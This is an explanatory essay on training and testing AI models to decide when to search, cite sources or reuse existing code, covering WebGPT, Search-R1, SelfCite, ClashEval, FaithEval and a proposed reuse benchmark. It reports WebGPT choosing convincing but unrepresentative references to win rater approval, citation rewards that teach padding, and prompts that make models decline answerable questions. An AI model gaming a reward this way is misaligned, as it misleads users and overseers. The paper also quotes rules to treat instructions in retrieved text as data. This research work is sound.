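OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to train a model to search. It gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links and save quotations as references. The model first learned from about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. Other people compared pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

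The references made judging easier, because raters could check a claim against its source without doing their own research. But a reward based on what raters find convincing encourages a model to pick favourable references, even if they don't reflect the evidence as a whole. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this. When someone asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, WebGPT quoted an unreliable source and replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

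*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes a system called GopherCite. A program confirmed that each quotation appeared word for word in the source, and a reward model trained on human ratings judged whether the quotation supported the answer. The system could also decline to answer when the reward model scored its answer too low.

In 2023 Akari Asai and colleagues introduced Self-RAG, a language model trained to decide when to search. It writes special markers in its output to indicate whether to retrieve passages, whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports the sentence. Another model had added such markers to the training examples, so Self-RAG learned to imitate that model's labels rather than learning by trial and error when a search would help.

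### Reinforcement learning with a search tool

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, applied this to search. The model reasons in writing and can issue a query at any point. The system then pauses it, adds the search results to its input and lets it continue until it gives an answer or reaches a limit. Training adjusts only the probabilities of text the model wrote, because otherwise it would also learn to produce the retrieved documents. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the right one and 0 otherwise:

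$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer is right}]$$

One of the two training algorithms they used, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times. In its standard form, it scores attempt $i$ by comparing its reward $R_i$ with those of the other attempts:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. Jin and colleagues report that, with a 7-billion-parameter model, Search-R1 scored 41% higher than various RAG systems, and with a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% higher. These are relative gains, not percentage points.

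The reward does not penalize searching, so a model has reason to search whenever it might help even slightly. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with this kind of reward. After only 50 training steps, it almost never answered without searching. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence.

The obvious remedy is to subtract a price $c$ for each search. But suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly from memory and a 90% chance after one search:

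| Price of a search | Expected reward for guessing | Expected reward for searching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.895 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

If the penalty for searching, $c$, is 0.40, training favours a guess that is wrong 40% of the time. The earlier rule for weighing reuse against generation suggests a much lower penalty. If a search costs 1 dollar and a wrong answer costs 200 dollars, $c$ should be 1/200, or 0.005.

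However, even a small penalty for searching can make a model search too little. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward of $1 - 0.05n$ for a right answer after $n$ searches and 0 for a wrong one. In the example above, searching would still earn $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$, well above 0.60. Yet the trained models often skipped searches they needed.

GRPO's formula may help explain this. If a model answers an easy question correctly in all eight attempts, four with one search and four without, the attempts with a search get a reward of 0.95 and the others get 1. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns these rewards into scores of −1 and +1, the same scores that four wrong and four right answers would get. So on questions the model always gets right, training discourages searching as strongly as it discourages errors elsewhere, and the model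 may carry the habit of not searching over to harder questions.

### Separating the decision from the answer

AdaSearch trains a model in two stages, without penalising it for searching. In the first, the model practises answering each question both from memory and with search, and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer either way. The trainers then have it answer each question several times from memory, and label the question "yes" if at least half of the answers are right and "no" otherwise. In the second stage, the model reasons about whether it can answer without searching, and gets a reward of 1 for predicting the label. The finished model makes this prediction first, then answers from memory if it predicts "yes" and searches if it predicts "no".

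Lin and colleagues compared these methods on seven sets of questions. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B. The "decision bonus" is an extra 0.5 for searching when the original model usually got the question wrong, or for not searching when it usually got it right.

| Training | Right answers | Needless searches avoided | Skipped searches where memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0% | Almost never skipped |
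| Price of 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 76.8% | 63.9% |
| Decision bonus | 34.1% | 70.3% | 58.0% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 68.8% | 54.9% |

AdaSearch lost the fewest right answers of the three methods that cut down on searching. But when it skipped the search, its answers from memory were wrong more than half of the time. Searching might not have corrected all of those errors, so the last column overstates the harm.

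The threshold for the "yes" label sets how often the model must answer a question correctly for the question to count as known. At 50%, the model can be wrong in half of its attempts. That may be acceptable for trivia but not for a child's dose of medicine. When Lin and colleagues raised the threshold above 50%, the model searched more and gave more right answers.

Tang and colleagues kept a price but charged it only for searches that seemed needless. During training, their model attempts each question with and without a search engine. For an attempt with $N$ searches and a fully correct answer, they add to the reward

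$$\begin{cases} -\alpha N & \text{if the model can answer from memory} \\ -\alpha \max(0,\, N - N_{\min}) & \text{if it succeeds only with search} \\ 0 & \text{if neither is clear} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is the price and $N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of searches in any successful attempt at that question. Wrong answers get no adjustment, so the model can't gain by giving up early. They also leave the price out until accuracy stops improving, so that the model learns to search well before it learns to search less.

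They update these categories throughout training because the model's knowledge changes. In one run, the share of questions it could answer without search rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between steps 100 and 300. A fixed penalty on every search gave lower accuracy than no penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. With their method, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.7% accuracy and 0.97 searches per question. The most accurate competing method reached 49.8% but used 2.19 searches per question.

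A lucky attempt could make $N_{\min}$ too low, because if the model guesses right after one search, every further search looks unnecessary. Both methods also check the model's memory against a fixed answer key. If the key predates March 2026, a model would get the full reward for answering from memory that Vancouver is eight hours behind London in winter. It would then learn to skip the search for facts that can change. Trainers could reduce this risk by always labelling questions about current rules, prices and versions as needing a search.

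Some systems need more searching. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a bonus for each tool call, up to 30 calls, because its search engine depends on exact keywords and the model may have to try many wordings. The model gets the bonus only if the answer itself earns some reward, so extra calls add nothing to a wrong answer, but a right answer after 30 calls still earns more than the same answer after three. *SearchMaster* (2026) penalises a model that keeps opening documents it has already seen.

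A reward for the final answer also can't show which step went wrong. A model can plan its searches well and then misread a page, and training will make the good plan less likely. *APEX-Searcher* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains planning and searching separately. It rewards a plan for matching one that people wrote, regardless of the final answer. On questions that need several facts, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 37.6% correctly, compared with 34.5% for the best other method.

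### How often models search too much

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in models that others had trained. Its benchmark has 1,188 questions, half of which nobody can answer as asked. Some of these are about the future, some contain a false assumption, and some leave out a necessary detail. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state. As with the two Vancouvers, the assistant has to ask which one the user means, because no search result can settle it.

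With search, the average accuracy of nine models on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they recognised fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of that drop. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average, and one improved slightly.

The increase in cost was much more consistent. Xie and colleagues calculate a cost per correct response, counting a justified refusal as correct:

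$$\frac{\sum (\text{tokens written} + 0.25 \times \text{tokens read} + 500 \times \text{searches})}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

The cost weights roughly follow commercial prices. The average cost doubled from 382 to 765. When OpenAI's o4-mini could make up to 19 rounds of searches, its accuracy rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven, while the cost kept rising. Raising reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost but improved accuracy on answerable questions by only half a point.

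Models can also search too little, as GPT-5.6 Luna did when it left a library unopened. The same model can search both too much and too little, so its average number of searches is a poor measure of how well it decides when to search. AdaSearch tested models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the over-searching study tested models from 2025 or earlier. The strongest assistants of late 2026 may be much better at deciding when to search.

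### Training models to quote and cite

After a good search, the model still has to base its answer on what it found and show where each claim came from. A developer might try to encourage this by paying for citations. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each citation 0.1:

| Answer | Chance of being right | Citations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with the one source it needs | 90% | 1 | 1.0 |
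| Careless, with many sources | 60% | 5 | 1.1 |

Training would favour the careless answer. Giving the bonus only for right answers would fix this case, because the careful answer would then score 0.99 and the careless one 0.90. But a careful answer with five citations would score 1.35, so the model would still learn to add unnecessary citations. The reward has to depend on whether each citation supports its sentence and whether that sentence needs a citation.

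SelfCite, a method that Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues published in 2025, does this without human ratings. Let $C$ be the whole document, $E$ the sentences that the model cites and $s$ the statement they should support. The reward is

$$\log P(s \mid E) - \log P(s \mid C \setminus E)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model itself gives to the statement. The reward is high if the model would still write the statement with only the cited sentences in front of it, and would be unlikely to write it without them. This turns the auditor's removal test into a reward. SelfCite improved a combined score for citation precision and recall by up to 5.3 points on a benchmark of long documents.

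This reward has weaknesses too. If the document states a fact twice and the model cites only one of the two places, removing that citation changes little, so a good citation scores poorly. Citing the whole document would score very well, so training needs a limit on how much text a model can cite. The model also scores its own citations, so a statement it remembers strongly will seem to need no source.

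In *Verifiable by Design* (2024), Jingyu Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to quote from documents they had already seen in training, such as Wikipedia pages. For each question a model wrote several answers, and training favoured those that shared longer runs of words with the trusted documents. The resulting models quoted up to 130% more text than the original models, with no loss in answer quality.

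When a model quotes from memory, a program can easily verify the quotation by searching for it in the trusted collection. But the model may perfectly quote an old edition. An exact quotation can also be irrelevant, as when a model accurately quotes an adult dose to the parent of a six-year-old.

### Instructions and tools

Developers and users can make an assistant look things up more or less often without training it. The simplest way is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Search-R1's prompt, for example, allowed the model unlimited searches, which can't have discouraged needless ones. Xie and colleagues tried to reduce over-searching by changing how they handled the questions and the retrieved documents. Both changes helped somewhat, but the models still didn't search sensibly.

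Coding agents also read instruction files, often named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that a project keeps alongside its code. The charity could use its file to name the function that reads the bank's dates and tell agents to call it instead of writing another. General training could not teach a model about this function, because it exists only in that project. But listing some useful functions can lead agents to search less for others, as happened in the RepoReuse experiment.

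A developer can also choose which tools the assistant has. If one of them returns the current UTC offset for any city, the assistant doesn't have to find and interpret a web page about clock changes. A private registry of approved packages also works regardless of how the model was trained. Restrictions like these are more dependable than instructions, but they cover only the cases somebody anticipated.

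Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers tool results, documents and search results that enter a conversation. Claude should treat any instructions in this material as information, not as commands, and should judge how reliable the material is. In the constitution's example, Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be more sceptical of a poor-quality website.

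OpenAI's Model Spec likewise gives no authority by default to instructions in tool outputs or quoted text. It also ranks answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The marking scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose also ranks no answer above a wrong one.

It is easier to write a rule that stops a model from obeying instructions on a web page than one for deciding whether to believe the page. Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, so only tests, including some that give the models false sources, can show how far the models comply.

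### Training for code and theorems

Published training on code and theorems mostly teaches models to find useful material. In *LeanDojo* (2023), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues used proofs from Mathlib to train a model in premise retrieval, teaching it to pick the lemmas that Mathlib's contributors had applied at each step. A second model learned to write the next step with the retrieved lemmas in its input.

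In 2024, Di Wu and colleagues trained Repoformer to predict whether seeing other files from a project would improve its code completion. It retrieved them only when it predicted a benefit, which made completion up to 70% faster without making it less accurate. This is close to the decision in AdaSearch, which came later. But a completion can match the expected text without calling the best existing function, and Repoformer's training didn't compare calling a function with rewriting it.

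None of these rewards directly favours reuse over an equally correct duplicate, and neither does a reward for passing tests, because a duplicate can pass them too. Trainers could add the reuse rate to the reward, since a program can compute it from the calls in new code. But as with citations, a bonus for every call would teach a model to call functions it doesn't need. The reward would have to count only calls to suitable functions, so someone would first have to decide which functions are suitable and when new code would be better.

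## Measuring whether a model defers at the right times

The number of times a model uses existing material doesn't show how often it should have, which is a problem for both testing and training deference. The model can err either by generating something new when a suitable artifact exists or by relying on an artifact that is wrong, out of date or a poor fit.

Suppose a test has 100 programming tasks. A suitable library is available in 60 of them, and in the other 40 the only library is tempting but unsuitable. A model that uses the library in 45 of the first group and 12 of the second has a hit rate of 45/60, or 75%, and a false-reuse rate of 12/40, or 30%.

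The reuse rate counts only suitable functions, so here it equals the hit rate. A model that uses every library it finds would therefore get a perfect reuse rate, even though it would be wrong on all 40 tasks with an unsuitable library.

The two errors rarely do equal harm. In the treasurer's sums, missing a suitable library cost 7 dollars more than using it, and picking a bad one cost 20 dollars more than writing new code. With those prices the example model wastes $15 \times 7 + 12 \times 20 = 345$ dollars over the 100 tasks:

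| Model | Hit rate | False-reuse rate | Waste if a wrong reuse costs $20 | Waste if it costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 75% | 30% | $345 | $2,505 |
| Always reuses | 100% | 100% | $800 | $8,000 |
| Never reuses | 0% | 0% | $420 | $420 |

If a wrong reuse costs more than about 26 dollars, the charity would do better with a model that never reuses anything.

The mix of tasks matters too. Let $s$ be the share of tasks with a suitable artifact, $a$ the hit rate, $b$ the false-reuse rate, $M$ the cost of a miss and $F$ the cost of a wrong reuse. The average waste per task is

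$$s\,(1-a)\,M + (1-s)\,b\,F$$

At the $20 price, this is $3.45 for the example model. If only 10% of tasks had a suitable library and the rest had a tempting bad one, it would be $5.58, compared with $0.70 for a model that never reuses. Testers should therefore publish both rates so that users can apply their own prices and mix of tasks.

### Setting a document against the model's memory

Researchers have studied both errors most closely with short factual questions, where the model can either use a document or answer from memory. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer. They then altered the answer in the document by different amounts. For example, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, and changed the city of Simferopol to Sevastopol or, as a joke,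 Simpsonsopolis.

Each model also answered every question without a document, which showed whether it already knew the answer. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o repeated the document's error 60.8% of the time and the 2024 Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When only the document was right, both models accepted its answer about 90% of the time. A test with only correct documents would have missed this difference between the models. Conversely, as Wu and colleagues note, a model could score perfectly on a test with only false documents by ignoring every document.

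Models were less likely to accept a document's answer when it was further from the truth. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the original document gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document and 30 mg with it. When the document was altered to give 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o still answered 20 mg, but it accepted 45 mg, one and a half times the correct maximum.

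Models were also less likely to follow a document when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence as the probability a model gave to the words of its answer without the document. In the steepest case, each 10-point rise in that probability went with a 4.5-point fall in how often the model followed the document.

A simple correction based on this ranks the model's confidence with and without the document, each against its usual level, and keeps the answer that ranks higher. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the conflicts from 61.5% to 75.4%. But it made GPT-4o follow wrong documents less often partly by making it keep its own wrong answers about four times as often as before.

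### Why benchmarks disagree about the right answer

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) also tested GPT-4o with false documents, but counted its answers as correct when they followed the documents. One part of the benchmark has about 1,000 school science questions, each with a made-up text supporting a false answer, such as that wood is magnetic. The prompt tells the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context". GPT-4o got 96.3% of the questions right with no text, but when given the false texts, it gave the false answer only 47.5% of the time.

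GPT-4o relied on documents too much by ClashEval's standard and too little by FaithEval's. These results don't conflict, because ClashEval measured whether a model reaches the true answer, while FaithEval measured whether it follows an instruction to use only the text.

A user may need an answer that matches the source or one that is factually correct. Someone who asks what a contract requires wants its actual terms, even if they are odd. Similarly, an answer about a novel has to follow the novel, and an answer about legal time in Vancouver has to follow the province's decision. But a parent who asks about a dose wants the right dose, even if the assistant has retrieved a page with a misprint. A benchmark score is therefore useful only if the reader knows which of these situations it represents.

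Some later work treats following the document as good behaviour in general. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety and security tests, includes FaithEval and passes a model that strictly follows a false premise. *Context-DPO* (2024) trains models to stick to documents, and its measure counts the true answer as a failure when the document has a false one. A developer who chose a medical assistant by these scores could pick the one most likely to repeat a misprint in its source.

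The best response to a false document is often to report what it claims and explain why that is wrong. FaithEval accepts any response that mentions the expected answer, so this response could pass. The stricter measure in *Context-DPO* does not count an answer that the model mentions only to reject.

FaithEval's other two parts are less controversial. In 2,400 questions, the text lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In another 1,500, two documents disagree and the model should report a conflict. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, uses these 3,900 questions as one of its tests and omits the part with false science. The paper relates both skills to legal practice.

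### Newer tests

In FaithEval, different questions come with different kinds of text, so a model's score may depend on which questions had incomplete text. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models each question twice, once with a sufficient text and once with a text whose key information they had changed. A model gets a pair right if it answers in the first case and declines in the second, so a model that always answers or always declines scores zero.

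Most of the 39 open models tested, from seven families, answered too readily. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered in 23% of cases where it should have declined and declined in 7% of cases where it should have answered. It made the right decision on both cases in 70% of pairs. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning turned on, reached 75%. Reasoning had no consistent effect. It cut the rate of unsupported answers from 32% to 17% for Qwen3.5-9B but raised it from 28% to 57% for the newer Qwen3.6-27B.

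Zhang and colleagues told the models to rely only on the text, so they count a correct answer from memory as an error, which they call leakage, though for most users it would be a success. Joren and colleagues had found that models could often answer correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient. An assistant that scored perfectly on the pairs would give none of those answers.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, again scored answers by whether they were true. They took 3,629 questions about dated events and had a model write three short news-style passages for each, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a false answer and one with no answer. They also asked each question without a passage. The newest of their six models was GPT-5.1, from November 2025.

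They compared several prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they conflicted. The "verify" prompt told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from the passage or decline. For events before the models' training data ended, the results were:

| Model | Repeated the false answer: neutral | Verify | Right with the true passage: neutral | Verify |
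|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

A prompt that sounds careful made results worse with both false and true passages. A false passage that is fluent and consistent can pass a check for sufficiency and consistency, and the prompt then instructs the model to answer from it. With true passages, the models lost points mostly by declining to answer.

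Lai and Huang partly separated the two effects with 902 questions about events after the models' training data ended. Putting the passage first without asking for a check raised the share of false answers in all five models they tested this way, and adding the check lowered it. For o4-mini, the share was 82.3% with the neutral prompt, 97.3% with the passage first, and 95.6% with the check added. The prompts also differed in wording, which may explain some of the differences.

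A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to put its own knowledge first worked much better than the verify prompt on the older events. With the verify prompt, GPT-5.1 had switched from the right answer to the planted one on 552 questions, and with the warning it answered 546 of those correctly. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than a percentage point.

That result probably makes the warning look more effective than it is. Most of the questions are about one-time events, such as whom Joe Biden picked to lead the US health department in December 2020, so an answer the model remembers correctly doesn't go out of date. A fair test of such a prompt also needs facts that have changed since training, such as Vancouver's time.

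For events after its training data ended, GPT-5.1 repeated 92% of the planted answers even with the neutral prompt. This is weak evidence of poor judgement because GPT-5.1 had almost no basis for judging the planted answers. Without the passages, the models could answer at most 10% of the questions about these events, and the passages named no source. A person who read one plausible news report about an unfamiliar event would probably believe it.

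Lai and Huang's method of testing each model's knowledge matters for the scoring. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks, including ClashEval, for deciding in advance which questions contain a conflict without checking what each model believes. This seems too harsh on ClashEval, whose error rates depend on the answer each model gives without the document. But one answer is a noisy measure of belief, since a model may guess right once and wrong the next time.

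### What tests of code leave out

A model that receives one document doesn't have to search for it, and it can ignore the document at no cost. A coding agent has to find the library first, and writing a substitute takes work. Existing tests of agents cover parts of this decision:

| Test | Suitable code | Tempting unsuitable code | Instruction | Standard for a good choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibraryUseBench | Supplied | None planted | Use the library | Experts' programs |
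| RepoReuse | Hidden in the project | None planted | Reuse code where sensible | One reference solution |
| Amplifying's counts | Anything available | None planted | None about reuse | None |

LibraryUseBench measures how well a model uses a library, not whether it would have looked for one. Orlanski and colleagues designed it this way because they wanted to know how much a library can simplify a program. They selected problems in which the library saves a lot of code, so the set contains few cases where writing something new is the better choice.

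Amplifying's counts measure what an agent chooses when nobody names a tool, but there is no right answer to compare those choices with. Ong and Vikati call their work a study of revealed preferences and say they can't tell whether a model picks a tool for its quality or because its training data mentioned it often. Amplifying found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made the same build-or-buy decision 95% of the time, but this doesn't show that the decisions were right, because related models can make the same mistakes.

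The counts also leave out what may be some of the best responses. In February, 357 of Claude Code's 2,430 responses contained no clear choice of tool. In 136 of these, it asked a question first, such as how many background jobs the user expected to run. An assistant that doesn't know whether a library fits should often ask, so a test of deference needs a way to credit such questions.

RepoReuse comes closest to measuring initiative, since agents have to find the library's useful functions themselves. Ma and colleagues deleted the project's tests and version history so agents couldn't find hints in them. But the targets come from one reference solution, and only direct calls count. An agent gets no credit for calling a public function that calls the target, although many programmers would prefer to use the public function. Because every target is suitable by definition, RepoReuse has a hit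 rate but no false-reuse rate.

Pass rates can't fill these gaps, since duplicate code passes too.

### A proposal for a fuller test

A test of the whole decision could combine parts of these designs. What follows is a proposal, not an existing benchmark.

Each task would come in three matched versions. Suppose the task is to add a page showing the charity's donations by month. In the first version, the project contains a function that correctly reads the bank's dates with the day first. In the second, the function has the same name and looks almost the same, but it reads the month first. Someone wrote it for the charity's previous bank, with a note about this at the top of the file. The sample statements cover only the first twelve days of a month, so this function runs without an error and counts a donation from 3 April as one from 4 March. The third version has no such function, which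 shows how well the agent does alone.

The agent should call the function in the first version and write or adapt code in the second. Only the important detail changes between versions, as in Zhang and colleagues' pairs, so the agent can't succeed by learning to avoid functions with certain names. Each version would run in a fresh session.

The test needs several kinds of unsuitable artifact, including some with bugs, some that their maintainers have replaced, and some that work well for a different purpose. As in ClashEval, the flaws should range from subtle to obvious, to show how bad a mismatch has to be before the agent notices it. The agent must be able to find evidence of each flaw, for example in the documentation, a deprecation notice or a security advisory. Otherwise the test would reward general suspicion, just as FutureBench's unsourced passages reward suspicion of unfamiliar events.

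The prompt in the main run would not mention reuse. A second run would add one sentence telling the agent to use existing code where suitable. If the hit rate rose from 75% to 90%, the agent would have been able to handle those extra 15% of cases but unlikely to do so unprompted. If the false-reuse rate also rose, the added sentence would have made the agent less selective.

Several programmers could solve each task independently, so that the test doesn't depend on one reference solution. The testers would accept any suitable function the programmers called and drop tasks where the programmers disagreed about whether to reuse one. They could also compare finished programs written with and without the function, as Orlanski and colleagues did for whole libraries. If the function doesn't make the program simpler or more reliable, the agent shouldn't lose points for ignoring it.

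Three scores would cover different parts of the result:

- **Outcome.** Hidden tests check that the page is right. Then the bank changes its date format, and the testers count how many places in the code someone has to edit. This exposes duplicates that the hidden tests miss.
- **Choice.** The session log shows whether the agent called the function, adapted it, wrote its own, asked a question or gave up. The testers compute the hit rate, the false-reuse rate and the expected waste.
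- **Stated reason.** The agent explains its choice in a sentence or two, and the testers compare this with the flaw they planted.

The agent's reason for rejecting a function matters because it can be right by accident. If it rejects the month-first function because it "prefers self-contained code", it will probably also reject the matched version, which reads dates correctly. If it says the function reads dates in the wrong order, it should use the matched version. The stated reason may not be what caused the agent's choice, so testing it with the matched version is a useful check.

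Using a model to grade the answers would bring back the original problem. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies graders whose training conflicts with the answer key. A grader that learned Vancouver's old clock rules in training could mark a correct answer wrong even when it is given the right answer. Programs can check the calls and test results, and people should check at least a sample of the reasons.

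The two rates don't determine how many pairs an agent gets right. An agent with a 75% hit rate and a 30% false-reuse rate on the same tasks could get both versions right on anywhere from 45% to 70% of them. A high figure would mean its errors are concentrated in a few difficult tasks, while a low figure would mean it often treats both versions alike.

The test would also need to be fairly large. With 40 unsuitable artifacts, a measured false-reuse rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. With 400, the interval narrows to about 26% to 35%. Making hundreds of realistic unsuitable artifacts would take a lot of work, and agents might become unusually careful if they noticed that many libraries had problems. Including tasks with suitable code would help make the unsuitable artifacts harder to notice.

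Published tasks can end up in training data. Lai and Huang recommend keeping one fixed set of questions to compare models over time, adding a new set regularly, and reporting results on the two separately. The same plan would work here.

The design could extend beyond code, but the scoring would have to change. In Lean, a matched pair could offer one correct definition of `IsPrime` and one that wrongly excludes 2 and 3. The kernel would accept correct proofs about either, so a person would have to check the final theorem. In medicine, the pair could be a children's guideline and an adult guideline for the same drug. Clinicians would have to write the answer key and update it when the guidelines change.
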